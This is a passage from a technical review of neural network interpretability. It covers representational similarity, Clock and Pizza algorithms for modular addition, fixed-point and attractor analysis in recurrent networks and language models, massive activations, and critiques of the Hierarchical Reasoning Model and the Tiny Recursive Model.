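These guarantees weaken quickly for large networks with redundant parts. If a task requires 30 units, the first theorem guarantees that 30% of the units match in a layer of 100, but only 3% in a layer of 1,000. BERT can lose most of its attention heads with little effect, which suggests that real networks may be far from minimal. Yamins and Nayebi argue that real networks probably use a good share of their width, since larger models keep improving, but they haven't measured it. Networks A and B from earlier are extremely redundant, because all 100 of their units end up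 with the same activity.

Real networks also match only approximately at the final layer, and the mismatch can grow as the argument moves back through the layers. If each layer can triple the mismatch, five layers can multiply its square by 59,049, which may leave no guarantee that the earlier layers match. Yamins and Nayebi don't calculate this growth for real architectures. They also leave open whether training tends to produce the exceptional weights for which zippering fails.

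The theory could explain the missing shared units in vision transformers. It predicts matching units inside a transformer's attention and feedforward parts but not in the residual stream, where Kapoor and colleagues looked. It doesn't explain why similarity appears so early in training, because the theorems cover networks that have already solved the task. Yamins and Nayebi also cite work in which harder tasks made the dynamics of separately trained recurrent networks more similar but their weights less similar.

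### Adding numbers on a clock

Two networks with similar representations may still compute their answers differently. In small networks, researchers can sometimes work out the whole algorithm. They often use modular addition, a task from the grokking experiments. Given a and b, the network must produce the remainder when a + b is divided by n.

In 2023, Neel Nanda and colleagues described one way that networks add numbers modulo n, later called the *Clock*. The network places each number a on a circle at an angle of 360° × fa/n, where f is a whole number called the *frequency*. *Uncovering a Universal Abstract Algorithm for Modular Addition in Neural Networks* (McCracken, Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues, 2025) summarises the Clock and the alternative solutions.

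When n = 12 and f = 1, the numbers are arranged as on an ordinary clock face, with 8 at 240° and 9 at 270°. To compute 8 + 9, adding the angles gives 510°, which is the same as 150°, the position of 5. The network then scores each possible answer by the cosine of its angle from 150°. The correct answer scores 1, and 4 and 6 score almost as high, at 0.87.

A second frequency helps separate them. With f = 5, consecutive numbers are 150° apart, so 4 and 6 score −0.87. When the network adds the scores from both frequencies, 5 has the highest total, 2. The next highest is 1, for 3 and 7, while 4 and 6 get 0. Nanda's networks used between three and eight frequencies.

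In *The Clock and the Pizza* (2023), Ziqian Zhong and colleagues described another method. A *Pizza* network takes the midpoint between the two positions on the circle instead of adding their angles. For 8 and 9, the midpoint is at 255°, 0.97 of the way from the centre to the rim. For 0 and 5, which have the same answer, it is at 75° and only 0.26 of the way out. These midpoints are on opposite sides of the centre, on the same line through it. Each answer has its own line, like the cuts across a pizza, and later layers identify the line.

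The midpoint of 2 and 8 is the centre, which lies on every line, so this method can't add them on a 12-hour clock. If n is odd, no two numbers are exactly opposite each other, which avoids the problem. The signal is still weak for nearly opposite numbers, whereas in a Clock it is equally strong for every pair.

Both methods can answer every question correctly, so the answers don't reveal which one a network uses. According to McCracken and colleagues, Zhong's group found that training settings could determine which method a network learned, and that a single network could contain both.

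### One algorithm or several

McCracken and colleagues argue that the Clock, the Pizza and the solutions of simpler networks are all versions of one algorithm, which resembles the Chinese remainder theorem. The theorem is about identifying a number from its remainders. For example, if a number from 0 to 11 leaves a remainder of 2 when divided by 3, it must be 2, 5, 8 or 11. If it also leaves a remainder of 1 when divided by 4, it must be 1, 5 or 9, so the number is 5.

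In their account, each frequency narrows down the answer in a similar but less precise way. A unit responds to a set of possible answers, strongly to some and weakly to others, and the network outputs the answer where the sets from different frequencies overlap most. The number of frequencies this requires grows only with the logarithm of n, and McCracken and colleagues found this growth in every type of network they compared. The Clock and the Pizza would then be like two computer programs that follow the same general procedure but store their data differently, so their circuits could still differ.

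Moisescu-Pareja, McCracken and colleagues (2025), in *On the geometry and topology of representations*, go further and argue that the circuits themselves are alike. They took a Clock network and a Pizza network published by Zhong's group and, in each, examined all the units tuned to one frequency together. In both networks, two directions accounted for over 99% of the variation in these units' inputs, and the points formed a disc, the shape that midpoints make. Both networks also responded most strongly when a and b were close together on the circle, which had been considered distinctive of Pizza networks, so by these tests the published Clock network works like a Pizza network.

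The architecture still affected the shape the points formed. In the simplest description of these networks, a unit receives cos(θ_a + φ) + cos(θ_b + ψ), where θ_a and θ_b are the angles of the two numbers, a and b, and φ and ψ are fixed shifts. If φ and ψ are equal in every unit, the points form a disc. In a network that received a and b through separate connections, the points lay on a torus, the surface of a ring doughnut, and took four directions to describe. Moisescu-Pareja and colleagues point out that the disc is a flattened projection of the torus, so the two shapes are related but not the same. The two papers share several authors, so they don't independently confirm each other.

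A similar dispute concerns other *groups*, which are sets of operations that can be combined and undone. Shuffles of a few cards form a group, and a network can learn to predict the combined effect of two shuffles. Bilal Chughtai and colleagues argued in *A Toy Model of Universality* (2023) that networks solve all such tasks by representing each operation as a matrix and multiplying the matrices. For modular addition, the matrices are rotations of a circle, as in the Clock.

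Dashiell Stander and colleagues then studied networks trained on shuffles under the same conditions and, as McCracken and colleagues recount, found circuits based on *cosets* instead. For example, all shuffles that move the first card to third place form one coset. With three cards, if one unit detects that the first card ends up third and another that the second ends up first, only one shuffle is possible.

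The two teams studied the same kind of network and disagreed about its algorithm. Similar networks can therefore appear to use different algorithms only because researchers describe them differently. McCracken and colleagues consider coset circuits compatible with their own account, because exact cosets are a special case of the looser sets that units detect in that account. For groups other than those of modular addition, they offer this only as a conjecture to test.

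### Where control lies in networks that match

Similarity scores such as CKA compare only activity, so they can't distinguish networks A and B. When some runs start with all units positive and the others with all units negative, the two networks settle into identical states and their CKA is 1, even though only B has a controlling unit.

For modular addition, the algorithm itself gives better evidence. The final scores are the sum of the contributions from each frequency, and no frequency controls the others. In the sum 8 + 9, removing the frequency f = 5 still leaves the answer 5 with the highest score, but its lead over the runners-up shrinks from 1 to 0.13. The frequencies therefore share control over the answer. Within each frequency, many units together represent a two-dimensional disc, which is another case of many components representing few directions. Ablation can test how much the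 answer depends on any one of those units.

Both networks form circles because of the task, since counting up by n always leads back to the same remainder. But the arithmetic does little to determine which frequencies a network uses. In the two published networks, the matching discs came from frequency 17 in the Pizza and frequency 21 in the Clock. Silencing every unit tuned to frequency 17 would damage the Pizza and might not affect the Clock.

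## Attractors in the activations of recurrent networks and language models

A recurrent network's activations can settle into an attractor, whereas a network that adds numbers on a clock computes its answer in a single pass. Researchers have to search for these attractors because their locations aren't obvious from the weights.

### Searching for fixed points

With the input held constant, a fixed point of a recurrent network's update rule F is a state h where F(h) = h. The quantity

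q(h) = ½‖F(h) − h‖²

is half the squared distance the state would move in the next step, so it is zero at a fixed point and positive everywhere else. David Sussillo and Omri Barak described a search based on it in 2013. The search starts from many different states and adjusts each one, leaving the weights alone, until q stops falling.

Running the network would miss some of the fixed points. A single unit with F(h) = tanh(2h) has the same three fixed points as networks A and B: 0, +0.9575 and −0.9575. From 0.3, it moves to 0.54, 0.79 and 0.92 and converges to 0.9575. Minimising q from 0.3 leads to 0 instead. The running network moves away from 0 because that state is unstable, but 0 marks the boundary between the two basins.

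Sometimes q has a local minimum slightly above zero. With F(h) = h + h² + 0.001, the state moves only 0.001 per step at h = 0 and takes about 100 steps to get past that point. In a task that lasts 30 steps, this slow point works much like a fixed point, and researchers usually count it as one.

The next step is to find out which fixed points are attractors. Close to a fixed point h*, the update is nearly linear:

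h(t) ≈ h* + J(h(t−1) − h*),

where J is the Jacobian of F at h*. Each step multiplies a disturbance along an eigenvector of J by its eigenvalue. The disturbance shrinks if the eigenvalue's magnitude is below 1 and grows if it is above 1. (Networks A and B changed continuously, so for them the dividing line was 0.) For the single unit, the eigenvalue is 0.166 at ±0.9575 and 2 at 0. In three steps, a disturbance of 0.01 shrinks to about 0.00005 near 0.9575 and grows to about 0.08 near 0.

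A network with many units has many eigenvalues at each fixed point. If some are above 1 in magnitude and others below, the point is a saddle, and the state moves toward it along some directions and away from it along others. A pair of complex eigenvalues makes a disturbance rotate around the fixed point. If it rotates by 3.6° per step, for example, it completes a turn every 100 steps.

### Thousands of networks, the same few patterns

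Maheswaranathan, Williams and colleagues used this search to test whether networks that learn the same task have the same fixed points (*Universality and individuality in neural dynamics across large populations of recurrent networks*, 2019). They trained four architectures: a plain recurrent network and three gated ones (the UGRNN, GRU and LSTM), whose extra units control how much of the old state to keep. They also varied the activation function (tanh or relu), the number of units (64, 128 or 256) and the strength of a penalty on large weights. They trained each of the 96 combinations with 30 random seeds, which gave 2,880 networks per task.

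In the first task, the network received three streams of occasional +1 and −1 pulses and had to remember the latest pulse in each. A representative network had eight stable fixed points, one for each possible combination of the three remembered pulses, arranged like the corners of a cube. Saddles with one, two or three unstable directions lay between these points and routed the state to the right corner when a pulse arrived.

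To compare networks, Maheswaranathan and colleagues nudged the state away from each fixed point 100 times and recorded where it ended up. They used the results to represent each network as a graph, with fixed points as nodes and the probabilities of moving between them as links. The graphs were very similar across architectures and activation functions.

The geometry of the activations, however, clustered by architecture and by activation function. The team compared the networks using CKA and a related method, SVCCA, which looks for the combinations of units in two networks that correlate best. In a different task, trained relu networks were on average closer to untrained relu networks than to trained tanh networks. The similarity scores therefore depended more on the type of unit than on whether the network could do the task.

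The second task was to produce a sine wave at a frequency set by a constant input. The networks had one fixed point for each input, in the middle of the loop that their activity traced. Each point was slightly unstable, with a pair of complex eigenvalues whose angle roughly matched the required frequency. The layout of these fixed points didn't vary systematically with architecture or activation function.

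The third task was to keep a running total of one of two noisy inputs while ignoring the other. This requires an approximate *line attractor*, a row of fixed points along which the state can rest at any value. A displacement along the row must neither shrink nor grow, so its eigenvalue must be very close to 1. Over the task's 30 steps, an eigenvalue of 0.99 preserves 74% of a stored value, while 0.9 preserves only 4%. All the architectures formed approximate line attractors, but in this task the layout of the fixed points did cluster by activation function. The plain networks stored the total in a single mode, while the gated ones spread it over many modes with eigenvalues near 1.

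The task itself explains much of the agreement. Any network that can hold three bits indefinitely without input needs at least eight attractors, one for each combination of bits, because two combinations that shared an attractor would become indistinguishable. The saddles can also follow from the task. Three separate copies of the tanh(2h) unit, one per bit, would have 27 fixed points: the 8 attractors at the corners, 12 saddles with one unstable direction, 6 with two, and 1 point with three. The comparison also left out networks whose number of fixed points differed from the most common number, though these were under 10% of the total.

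Networks A and B would have identical graphs, so a shared graph doesn't show which units control the state. The left eigenvector would be more informative because it shows which units can move the state. Maheswaranathan and colleagues found that plain networks take in the running total along the left eigenvector of their single slow mode. However, they counted the modes each architecture used, but not the units that contribute to each mode.

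### Collective variables and populations of units

Low-rank recurrent networks make the link between modes and units explicit. Beiran, Dubreuil and colleagues (2020), in *Shaping dynamics with multiple populations in low-rank recurrent networks*, study networks of N units in which the connection from unit j to unit i has the strength

Jᵢⱼ = (1/N) Σᵣ mᵢ⁽ʳ⁾nⱼ⁽ʳ⁾.

The sum has R terms, where R, the *rank*, is much smaller than N. In a rank-one network, every unit i has just two numbers: nᵢ, the weight of its contribution to a shared signal, and mᵢ, how strongly it receives that signal. Without outside input, unit i's total input settles to κmᵢ, where κ is the size of the signal and follows

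dκ/dt = −κ + (1/N) Σⱼ nⱼ tanh(mⱼκ).

One equation therefore describes the whole network, however many units it has. Describing a network of rank R takes R such variables, each a projection of all the units' activity onto one pattern.

Control in a low-rank network is not necessarily distributed. Low rank guarantees that there are few collective variables, but the spread of the n values determines how many units produce them. For example, A and B are both rank-one networks when written in terms of their units' inputs, and mᵢ is 1 for every unit in both. Every nᵢ is 2 in A, while in B unit 1 has an n of 200 and the other 99 units have an n of 0. Both networks follow dκ/dt = −κ + 2 tanh(κ), and κ settles at ±1.915.

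Beiran and colleagues draw each unit's numbers from bell-shaped (Gaussian) distributions and let the number of units, N, become very large, so no single unit can dominate. This makes their networks distributed by construction, at least within a *population*, a group of units whose numbers come from the same distribution.

A network with one population has at most two stable fixed points, whatever its rank, so it couldn't store the eight combinations in the memory task. Adding populations removes this limit, and with enough of them a rank-R network can approximate any system of R variables.

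Populations make this possible because they can respond differently to the same signal. A tanh unit passes on small changes in full when its input is near 0, but only about 7% of them when its input is 2. If the current state drives one population's inputs to 2 and leaves another's near 0, the second has far more influence on the collective variables, though a different state can reverse this.

This arrangement falls between distributed and hierarchical control. Silencing one unit in a population of a thousand would change almost nothing, while silencing the whole population could remove some of the attractors.

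### Two kinds of movement in a transformer

The fixed-point search requires a rule that the network applies repeatedly. An ordinary transformer doesn't have one within a single pass, because each layer has its own weights. A state that layer 10 leaves unchanged may be one that layer 11 changes a great deal. There are also only a few dozen layers, so nothing can settle in the long run. (Looped models, which apply the same layers many times, are an exception.)

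In *Chaos in reason*, Jaca, Török and Benedek (2026) distinguish two trajectories in a language model. A *vertical* trajectory follows the activations for one token, a word or piece of a word, from layer to layer. A *horizontal* trajectory stays at one layer and follows the activations for the newest token as the model writes. The horizontal trajectory comes from applying the same rule repeatedly, since the model uses the same weights for every token. But that rule acts on the earlier text in the model's context as well as the activations for the latest token.

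Horizontal attractors in the strict sense can occur. Chytas and Singh cite an experiment in which a language model repeatedly paraphrased its own output and ended up alternating between two versions, much like the pendulum that returns to its regular swing.

Jaca and colleagues found the opposite behaviour in ordinary generation. They made tiny changes to the numbers representing a prompt in a 1.5-billion-parameter model that always chose its most probable next token. In about 90% of pairs of runs, the two texts were identical at first, and the difference between their hidden states sometimes shrank. The runs separated quickly once one token differed.

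To find out what carries the difference forward, Jaca and colleagues limited how many previous tokens the model could attend to. With a window of one token, the runs never separated. With very small windows, they separated almost at once. With medium windows, they often didn't separate, because the altered prompt left the window while the texts were still identical. With large windows, the runs separated after a delay. Jaca and colleagues regard the separation as a sign of chaos, in which small differences grow exponentially, but the differences grew in jumps and an exponential curve fitted them poorly. The evidence for attractors is less direct for vertical trajectories.

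### Why an average isn't an attractor

Chytas and Singh (2026), in *Concept Attractors in LLMs and their Applications*, propose that a transformer's layers pull prompts about the same concept towards a common attractor. They usually define this attractor as the average hidden state of the concept's prompts at a chosen layer. They gave Llama 3.1 8B seven prompts about each of four fictional worlds, including *The Lord of the Rings* and *Star Wars*. At layer 24, the prompts formed four clear clusters, even though prompts in the same cluster shared almost no keywords.

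The clusters Chytas and Singh found show that the model represents related prompts similarly, which is convergence of representations within one network. An attractor also requires that states pushed away from it return, which Chytas and Singh don't test. The average of a set of points isn't evidence of an attractor, because any set has an average, whether or not anything moves towards it. For example, the average of points around a ring lies in the middle, where there are no points.

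They do fit a mathematical model of the attraction. For each concept separately, they look for a map V → MV + t that, applied several times, carries the prompts' initial states to their states at the chosen layer. They require M to be contractive, which means the map always brings points closer together. But every contractive map has exactly one fixed point, and applying the map repeatedly carries every starting point toward it. In one dimension, for example, V → 0.5V + 5 carries every number toward 10. So the fitted map would have an attractor whatever the data looked like. The map for *The Lord of the Rings* would also carry *Star Wars* prompts to the *Lord of the Rings* attractor, whereas the model's actual layers keep the two sets of prompts apart.

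The number and location of the attractors also depend on the researchers' choices. English sentences formed two attractors when they came from two datasets with different styles. Fictional worlds clustered at layer 24, programming languages at layer 19 and works of literature at layer 18.

The averages can still be used for *steering*, which means adding or subtracting a fixed pattern of activity to change what a model writes. Subtracting the average for toxic text at layer 16 of Llama 2 7B reduced a toxicity score from 71.6 to 37.7, slightly lower than the score from a method that requires paired examples. This shows that the average gives a useful direction, but it doesn't show that there is an attractor, because steering can work without one.

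### Probing activation space with circles

Finlayson, Pernice and colleagues (2026), in *Language Model Activations Inhabit Privileged Error-Correcting Basins*, test more directly what layers do to states near the ones a model normally visits. They take an activation x and move it around a circle centred on the origin:

γ(θ) = ‖x‖(u sin θ + x̂ cos θ).

Here x̂ is the direction of x, and u is a direction at right angles to it. The circle passes through x at θ = 0 and through −x at θ = 180°. Every point on the circle has the same length, so any difference in how the layers transform them comes from direction alone. The researchers pass the circle through one or more layers to get a new closed curve, η(θ).

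They make two measurements on this curve. *Norm growth* is ‖η(θ)‖/‖γ(θ)‖, the factor by which the layers lengthen the activation. *Speed* is how fast η moves as θ changes. The layers pack neighbouring points more tightly where the speed is low than elsewhere on the circle, and spread them apart where it is high.

The natural activations came from random positions in real documents. Finlayson and colleagues compared them with three kinds of synthetic activations. The first kind had random directions but realistic lengths. The *shuffled* activations took each coordinate from a different natural activation. The *Gaussian* activations matched the natural activations' average and all the correlations between coordinates, so they were the hardest to tell apart from real ones.

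In Llama 3.1 8B, OLMo 3 7B and Qwen 3 8B, natural activations were in a region of modest norm growth, with stronger growth on either side. At several layers, they were at a small peak within that region. Gaussian and shuffled activations were in the same region but not at the peak, and many layers reduced their norms.

A simple threshold on norm growth could therefore separate natural activations from synthetic ones. AUROC measures how well this works as the probability that a randomly chosen natural activation scores above a randomly chosen synthetic one, so 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. At each model's best layer, the AUROC against Gaussian activations was 0.965 for Qwen, 0.983 for Llama and 0.997 for OLMo. At the worst layer tested, the figures were 0.478, 0.555 and 0.618.

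The second test took circles that each passed through two activations and sent the circles through several layers. Two natural activations usually lay in separate low-speed regions with a high-speed barrier between them, while two synthetic ones generally shared one region. Barrier height distinguished natural pairs from synthetic ones with an AUROC between 0.938 and 0.996.

Finlayson and colleagues use the term "attracting basins" more loosely, for the low-speed regions. States in a true basin converge, but low speed only means that points spread apart less than they do elsewhere on the same circle. If a group of layers doubled distances near natural activations and multiplied them by five in between, the graph would show two basins even though no two points had moved closer together.

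Their best evidence of convergence comes from injecting synthetic activations partway through a model. After enough layers, these activations grew in length at about the same rate as natural ones, which suggests that they had moved into more natural regions. This evidence is indirect, because a similar growth rate doesn't show that an activation is close to any natural one.

### Steering from one basin to another

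Finlayson and colleagues also used the basins to steer Llama 3.1 from English to Chinese. They subtracted the average layer-16 activation for English Wikipedia text from the average for Chinese, then added the difference to English activations. The speed dipped at two places along this direction, one where the model tended to produce English and another where it tended to produce Chinese.

If steering works by moving activations between basins, the best strength should move each activation to the bottom of the next basin. The team compared this rule with a fixed strength, before and after tuning, and with the best possible strength for each token. The percentages below cover only the model's most probable next token. The rest of the output, such as punctuation, could belong to either language.

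| Choice of strength | Chinese: Wikipedia | Chinese: other web text | Not Chinese: Wikipedia | Not Chinese: other web text |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Fixed, untuned | 59.2% | 58.6% | 17.2% | 18.7% |
| Fixed, tuned | 68.1% | 74.8% | 11.2% | 8.2% |
| Bottom of the next dip | 69.1% | 77.9% | 10.6% | 6.6% |
| Best for each token | 79.1% | 82.4% | 4.4% | 3.9% |

Aiming for the dip worked better than tuning, and its advantage was larger on text unlike the Wikipedia articles used for tuning. The geometry therefore predicts something about behaviour. But most of the improvement over the untuned method came from tuning a single number, which requires no knowledge of basins.

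In another experiment, the team asked Llama 3 8B Instruct why the sky is blue and moved the activations at only the first token position of its response into a basin associated with refusals. The model refused to answer, and the activations at later positions fell into the refusal basin without further steering. A system with attractors would behave this way, but each new token also depends on the refusal text already generated, which could sustain the refusal even without basins.

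Both experiments intervene on a direction, and any number of components could produce the activity along it. Finlayson and colleagues interpret the English basin being larger than the Chinese and Greek ones as a sign of hierarchical representation. This is a hierarchy in how the model arranges languages, not in which components control others.

### Is the correction distributed?

Finlayson and colleagues attribute the return to natural regions to a "distributed error correcting mechanism". They also state that *feedforward layers*, the parts of a transformer that process each token's state separately, mainly mediate it. For this second claim, they cite their own observations and an online post, but report no experiment that removes the feedforward layers.

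Some of the results do support the two claims. The basins remain when the only other token is the marker for the start of the text, so they don't depend on attention to earlier words. The speed graphs of natural and synthetic activations look the same for a single layer and differ only after several layers. But attention still acts on the current token in these experiments, and one influential layer among several could produce the difference.

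Jaca and colleagues found that both the feedforward layers and attention could amplify small disturbances at every depth of their model, which seems to count against the feedforward layers. They credit *normalisation*, which rescales a state before each block processes it, with counteracting this amplification. However, a transformer adds each block's output to the residual stream, so the direction of the block's response matters as much as its size. Suppose a disturbance has length 1 and the feedforward block responds with a change of length 1.2. The total disturbance is then 2.2 if the two point the same way, 1.56 if they are at right angles and 0.2 if they are opposite.

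When Jaca and colleagues followed a disturbance through whole layers, it grew in the first few, stayed about the same size in the middle and shrank in the last ones. A disturbance of constant size can still lose influence if the state gets longer. If the state doubles in length, normalisation halves the disturbance that the next block receives. Some of the models' robustness could therefore come from dilution, without any component correcting the disturbance.

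An experiment could test the feedforward explanation by recording each feedforward block's output on a normal run, then disturbing the state and forcing the blocks to repeat their recorded outputs so that they can't respond to the disturbance. If the state no longer returned, the return would depend on their response. Doing the same with the attention blocks would provide a comparison.

Whether the correction is distributed is a separate question, and answering it requires intervening on one layer at a time. Suppose ten layers each remove 10% of the remaining error, leaving 35% of it at the end. Disabling one of them would leave 39%. If a single layer did all the correcting, the final error could also be 35%, but disabling that layer would leave 100%. Researchers would then have to repeat the test on groups of units within each layer, since a correction spread over ten layers could still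 depend on a few units in each. Later layers sometimes compensate for a disabled one, so researchers would also have to measure how those layers respond.

### Massive activations from a single layer

Another pattern in the same kinds of models looks far more hierarchical. In many language models, the state of one token, usually the first, contains a few numbers hundreds or thousands of times larger than those in other tokens' states. In *A Single Layer to Explain Them All*, Shi, Wang and colleagues (2026) traced these *massive activations* to one early layer in each of ten models, ranging from layer 2 to layer 7. In Qwen3-4B, it was always layer 7, for texts of about 10 to more than 1,000 tokens.

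Within that layer, normalisation enlarges the first token's state along certain coordinates, and the feedforward block then amplifies it enormously. The residual stream carries the result through the following layers, which barely change it. Many attention heads in those layers direct much of their attention to this token, a pattern known as an *attention sink*. One layer thus appears to influence how dozens of later layers operate.

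Shi and colleagues also report results that complicate this account. When they removed the feedforward block from the early critical layer, massive activations still appeared in the middle of the model but faded in deeper layers. Removing the normalisation step before the block made them smaller but didn't eliminate them. The model produces massive activations again in its last two layers, which the team doesn't explain. The critical layer seems to make the activations large and lasting, but other layers can start them too.

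The rest of the model depends on these values. A fine-tuned Qwen3-4B scored 80% on PIQA, a test with two answer choices per question. When the team set the largest coordinates of the first token's state to zero, the model's score fell to 49%, no better than guessing. Setting randomly chosen coordinates to zero reduced the score to 56%.

This makes the massive activations necessary, but it doesn't mean they control what the model does. After the critical layer, the first token's state is almost identical for every input, so it can't determine whether the model writes English or Chinese, or whether it answers or refuses. The later layers may have learned to rely on it as a fixed reference point. Evidence of hierarchical control would have to show that graded changes to the massive activation produce orderly changes in the model's behaviour.

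Massive activations and error-correcting basins can exist in the same model because they mostly involve different tokens. Finlayson and colleagues kept the start-of-text marker in all their reduced contexts because some models, especially Llama, use the first token as an attention sink. Without the marker, the one remaining token could acquire a massive activation. Their measurements therefore don't show whether the basins would survive without the sink. Disabling the critical early layer and repeating the circular probes at layer 16 would test whether the apparently distributed correction depends on something a single layer set up.

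## The Hierarchical Reasoning Model, whose convergence was credited to a hierarchy

The hierarchy in the Hierarchical Reasoning Model (HRM) was planned, unlike the massive activations in language models. HRM is a small puzzle-solving network in which a slow module guides a fast one, and its creators credited this arrangement with a useful form of convergence. Other researchers then rebuilt the network without the hierarchy to see whether it still worked.

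### Two modules at two speeds

Wang, Li and colleagues (2025), in *Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, describe a network of 27 million parameters. An input network turns a puzzle into numbers, x̃. Two recurrent modules work on them, and an output network produces the answer. Both modules are four-layer transformers of the same design, but each has its own weights. The fast module, L, keeps a state z_L, and the slow module, H, keeps a state z_H. One forward pass consists of N cycles of T steps:

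1. At each step, L computes a new z_L from its previous state, z_H and x̃. During this time z_H stays fixed.
2. After T steps, H computes a new z_H from its previous state and the latest z_L.
3. L begins the next cycle with the new z_H.
4. After N cycles, the output network reads the answer from z_H.

In the puzzle experiments, N and T were both 2, so the modules ran in the order L, L, H, L, L, H. An outer loop repeats this pass up to 16 times, starting each time from the previous pass's final states. During training, the program compares the answer with the solution after every pass and updates the weights, a method called *deep supervision*. A small extra output learns when to stop.

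### The case for hierarchical convergence

Wang and colleagues start from the problem that ordinary recurrent networks tend to settle too early. Once the state is close to a fixed point, each further step changes almost nothing, so running the network longer adds no useful computation.

HRM is supposed to avoid this. While z_H stays fixed, L moves towards an equilibrium that depends on z_H. When H updates z_H, the equilibrium moves and L starts converging again. Wang and colleagues call this *hierarchical convergence*. They argue that it gives the network N × T useful steps instead of T, with H setting the overall strategy and L doing the detailed search.

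The evidence came from the *forward residual*, the size of the change in a state from one step to the next. In an ordinary recurrent network, it quickly fell to nearly zero. In HRM, the residual of z_L fell within each cycle and jumped when z_H changed, while z_H converged steadily.

HRM performed well for a small network trained on only about 1,000 examples per task. It solved 55.0% of the puzzles in Sudoku-Extreme, a collection of very hard Sudokus, and found the shortest path in 74.5% of large mazes. An ordinary transformer of the same size solved none of the puzzles or mazes. On ARC-AGI-1, where the solver must work out a rule from a few pairs of coloured grids, HRM scored 40.3% and the transformer 21.0%. When trained on 3.8 million Sudokus, HRM came close to perfect accuracy, while standard architectures stopped improving as they got deeper.

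Wang and colleagues also found that the states of the trained H module spread over about 90 directions and those of L over about 30, as measured by the participation ratio. In an untrained copy, the figures were about 41 and 42. They compare the difference between the trained modules with one between higher and lower areas of the mouse cortex, but acknowledge that the evidence is correlational. A simpler possible explanation is that z_H needs more directions just because the output network reads the answer from it and different puzzles have different solutions.

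The residuals are weak evidence for a hierarchy too, because a slow module that plans nothing can produce the same pattern. Suppose the fast state follows z_L ← ½z_L + ¼z_H + 1, and after every fourth step z_H becomes the average of itself and z_L. If both start at 0, z_L changes by 1, 0.5, 0.25 and 0.125 in the first cycle. After z_H updates, the change in z_L jumps to 0.30, then shrinks to 0.04 by the end of the second cycle. The third cycle starts with another jump, to 0.21. The changes in z_H shrink steadily, from 0.94 to 0.75 to 0.57. The jumps come from the update schedule, and z_H is only a running average of past values of z_L.

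### Replacing the hierarchy with a plain transformer

In August 2025, ARC Prize, which runs the ARC-AGI tests, published its own analysis, *The Hidden Drivers of HRM's Performance on ARC-AGI*. It first confirmed that the model works, with a score of 32% on hidden ARC-AGI-1 tasks, which ARC Prize considered impressive for the model's size. The model scored 2% on the harder ARC-AGI-2.

The team then replaced the two modules with a plain transformer of about the same size and kept everything else, including the outer loop. Without any tuning, the transformer came within about 5 percentage points of HRM. The two performed equally well with a single pass, and HRM did better with more passes, but the gap narrowed as the number of passes grew. HRM also does more computation per pass, which may explain part of its lead. Changing the number of H or L steps from two made HRM worse, so the inner schedule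 had some effect.

The outer loop mattered much more. Allowing a second pass in training raised the score by 13 points, and allowing eight doubled it. Most of this benefit came from training with the loop rather than using it at test time. A model trained with up to 16 passes but tested with only one scored over 15 points higher than a model trained and tested with one. That gain can't come from states settling over many passes, because the model made only one pass when tested.

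This probably explains why the transformer in the original comparison did so badly. Wang and colleagues credit HRM's lead over that transformer on ARC-AGI-1 to the hierarchical framework and the adaptive stopping rule together, so their comparison didn't isolate the hierarchy's effect.

In *Hierarchical Reasoning Models*, Ge, Liao and Poggio (2025) removed the slow module and doubled the fast one to eight layers, which left one module with one state. The simpler network did as well as the original or slightly better, and training took 1 hour 48 minutes instead of 4 hours 21 minutes. In another experiment, they gave every Sudoku the same number of passes, and the original HRM did best with the maximum number. Its learned stopping rule didn't improve accuracy. They question whether HRM is really recurrent or works more like a very deep feedforward network.

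### One network instead of two

In *Less is More*, Jolicoeur-Martineau (2025) introduced the Tiny Recursive Model (TRM), which replaces HRM's two four-layer modules with one two-layer network that does both jobs. TRM still keeps two states. She interprets y (formerly z_H) as the current draft of the answer and z (formerly z_L) as the reasoning that led to it. The network updates z six times, then uses the result to update y once, and runs this cycle three times per pass.

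She tested one version with attention and another that replaces attention with a simpler way of combining information across the grid.

| Task | HRM | TRM with attention | TRM without attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sudoku-Extreme | 55.0% | 74.7% | 87.4% |
| Maze-Hard | 74.5% | 85.3% | 0.0% |
| ARC-AGI-1 | 40.3% | 44.6% | 29.6% |
| ARC-AGI-2 | 5.0% | 7.8% | 2.4% |

The version with attention has 7 million parameters and beat HRM on all four tasks. The version without attention did best on Sudoku but solved no mazes, so the choice of layer can matter far more than the number of modules. *Tiny Recursive Models on ARC-AGI-1* (Roye-Azar, Vargas-Naranjo and colleagues, 2025) points out that TRM's original results left it unclear how much of the ARC score came from the architecture and how much from extra computation at test time or task-specific knowledge.

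TRM differs from HRM in many ways, so changing one feature at a time gives the most useful evidence. On Sudoku-Extreme, giving TRM separate networks for its two jobs, and therefore a separate slow module, lowered its accuracy from 87.4% to 82.4%, even though this doubled the number of parameters.

TRM worked better with two states. Its accuracy fell to 71.9% when it carried only one state from pass to pass, and to 77.6% when it carried seven. TRM still updates z more often than y, so it keeps a hierarchy in the sense of slow and fast variables, but without a separate controlling module. Ge and colleagues' one-state network did as well as HRM, so the benefit of a second state may depend on the rest of the design.

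### Whether the states reach a fixed point

Jolicoeur-Martineau also objects to the way HRM uses convergence in training. Normally, the training program traces the loss back through every step of a recurrent network, so it must store all the intermediate states. HRM's training program traces the loss back only through the last step of each module.

Wang and colleagues justify this shortcut with a theorem about fixed points. If z* = F(z*), the effect of the weights θ on z* is

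∂z*/∂θ = (I − J)⁻¹ ∂F/∂θ,

where J is the Jacobian of F at z*. This requires only the final state, and HRM simplifies it further by replacing (I − J)⁻¹ with I. Take F(z) = 0.5z + θ, which has its fixed point at 2θ. Increasing θ by 1 moves the fixed point by 2, while the shortcut gives 1. An error of this kind may be tolerable, but the formula itself applies only if the state has reached a fixed point.

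Jolicoeur-Martineau argues that HRM's states probably haven't converged, because training applies the one-step gradient shortcut after only four module updates. The residual plot that Wang and colleagues offer as evidence comes from a run with seven cycles of seven steps, while their experiments used two cycles of two steps. She notes that even in that plot, both residuals stayed clearly above zero.

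Her model instead backpropagates the loss through a full cycle, so it doesn't need the assumption. When she put HRM's shortcut into TRM, accuracy on Sudoku-Extreme fell from 87.4% to 56.5%. She also tried a solver that searches for the fixed point directly, but it slowed training and worsened the results, and she concluded that reaching a fixed point isn't essential.

Es'kin and Smorkalov (2026), in *Dynamical Systems Theory Behind a Hierarchical Reasoning Model*, drew nearly the opposite conclusion. They added terms to the loss that push the state towards a stable equilibrium, and their 5-million-parameter model solved 93.7% of Sudoku-Extreme. A version with 0.26 million parameters solved 85.4%. Convergence may therefore help when a model is trained for it directly. But they also added a term that keeps the states from becoming too alike and changed how training balances the parts of the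 loss, so their main comparison with TRM doesn't show how much of the gain came from convergence.

### Settling on the wrong answer

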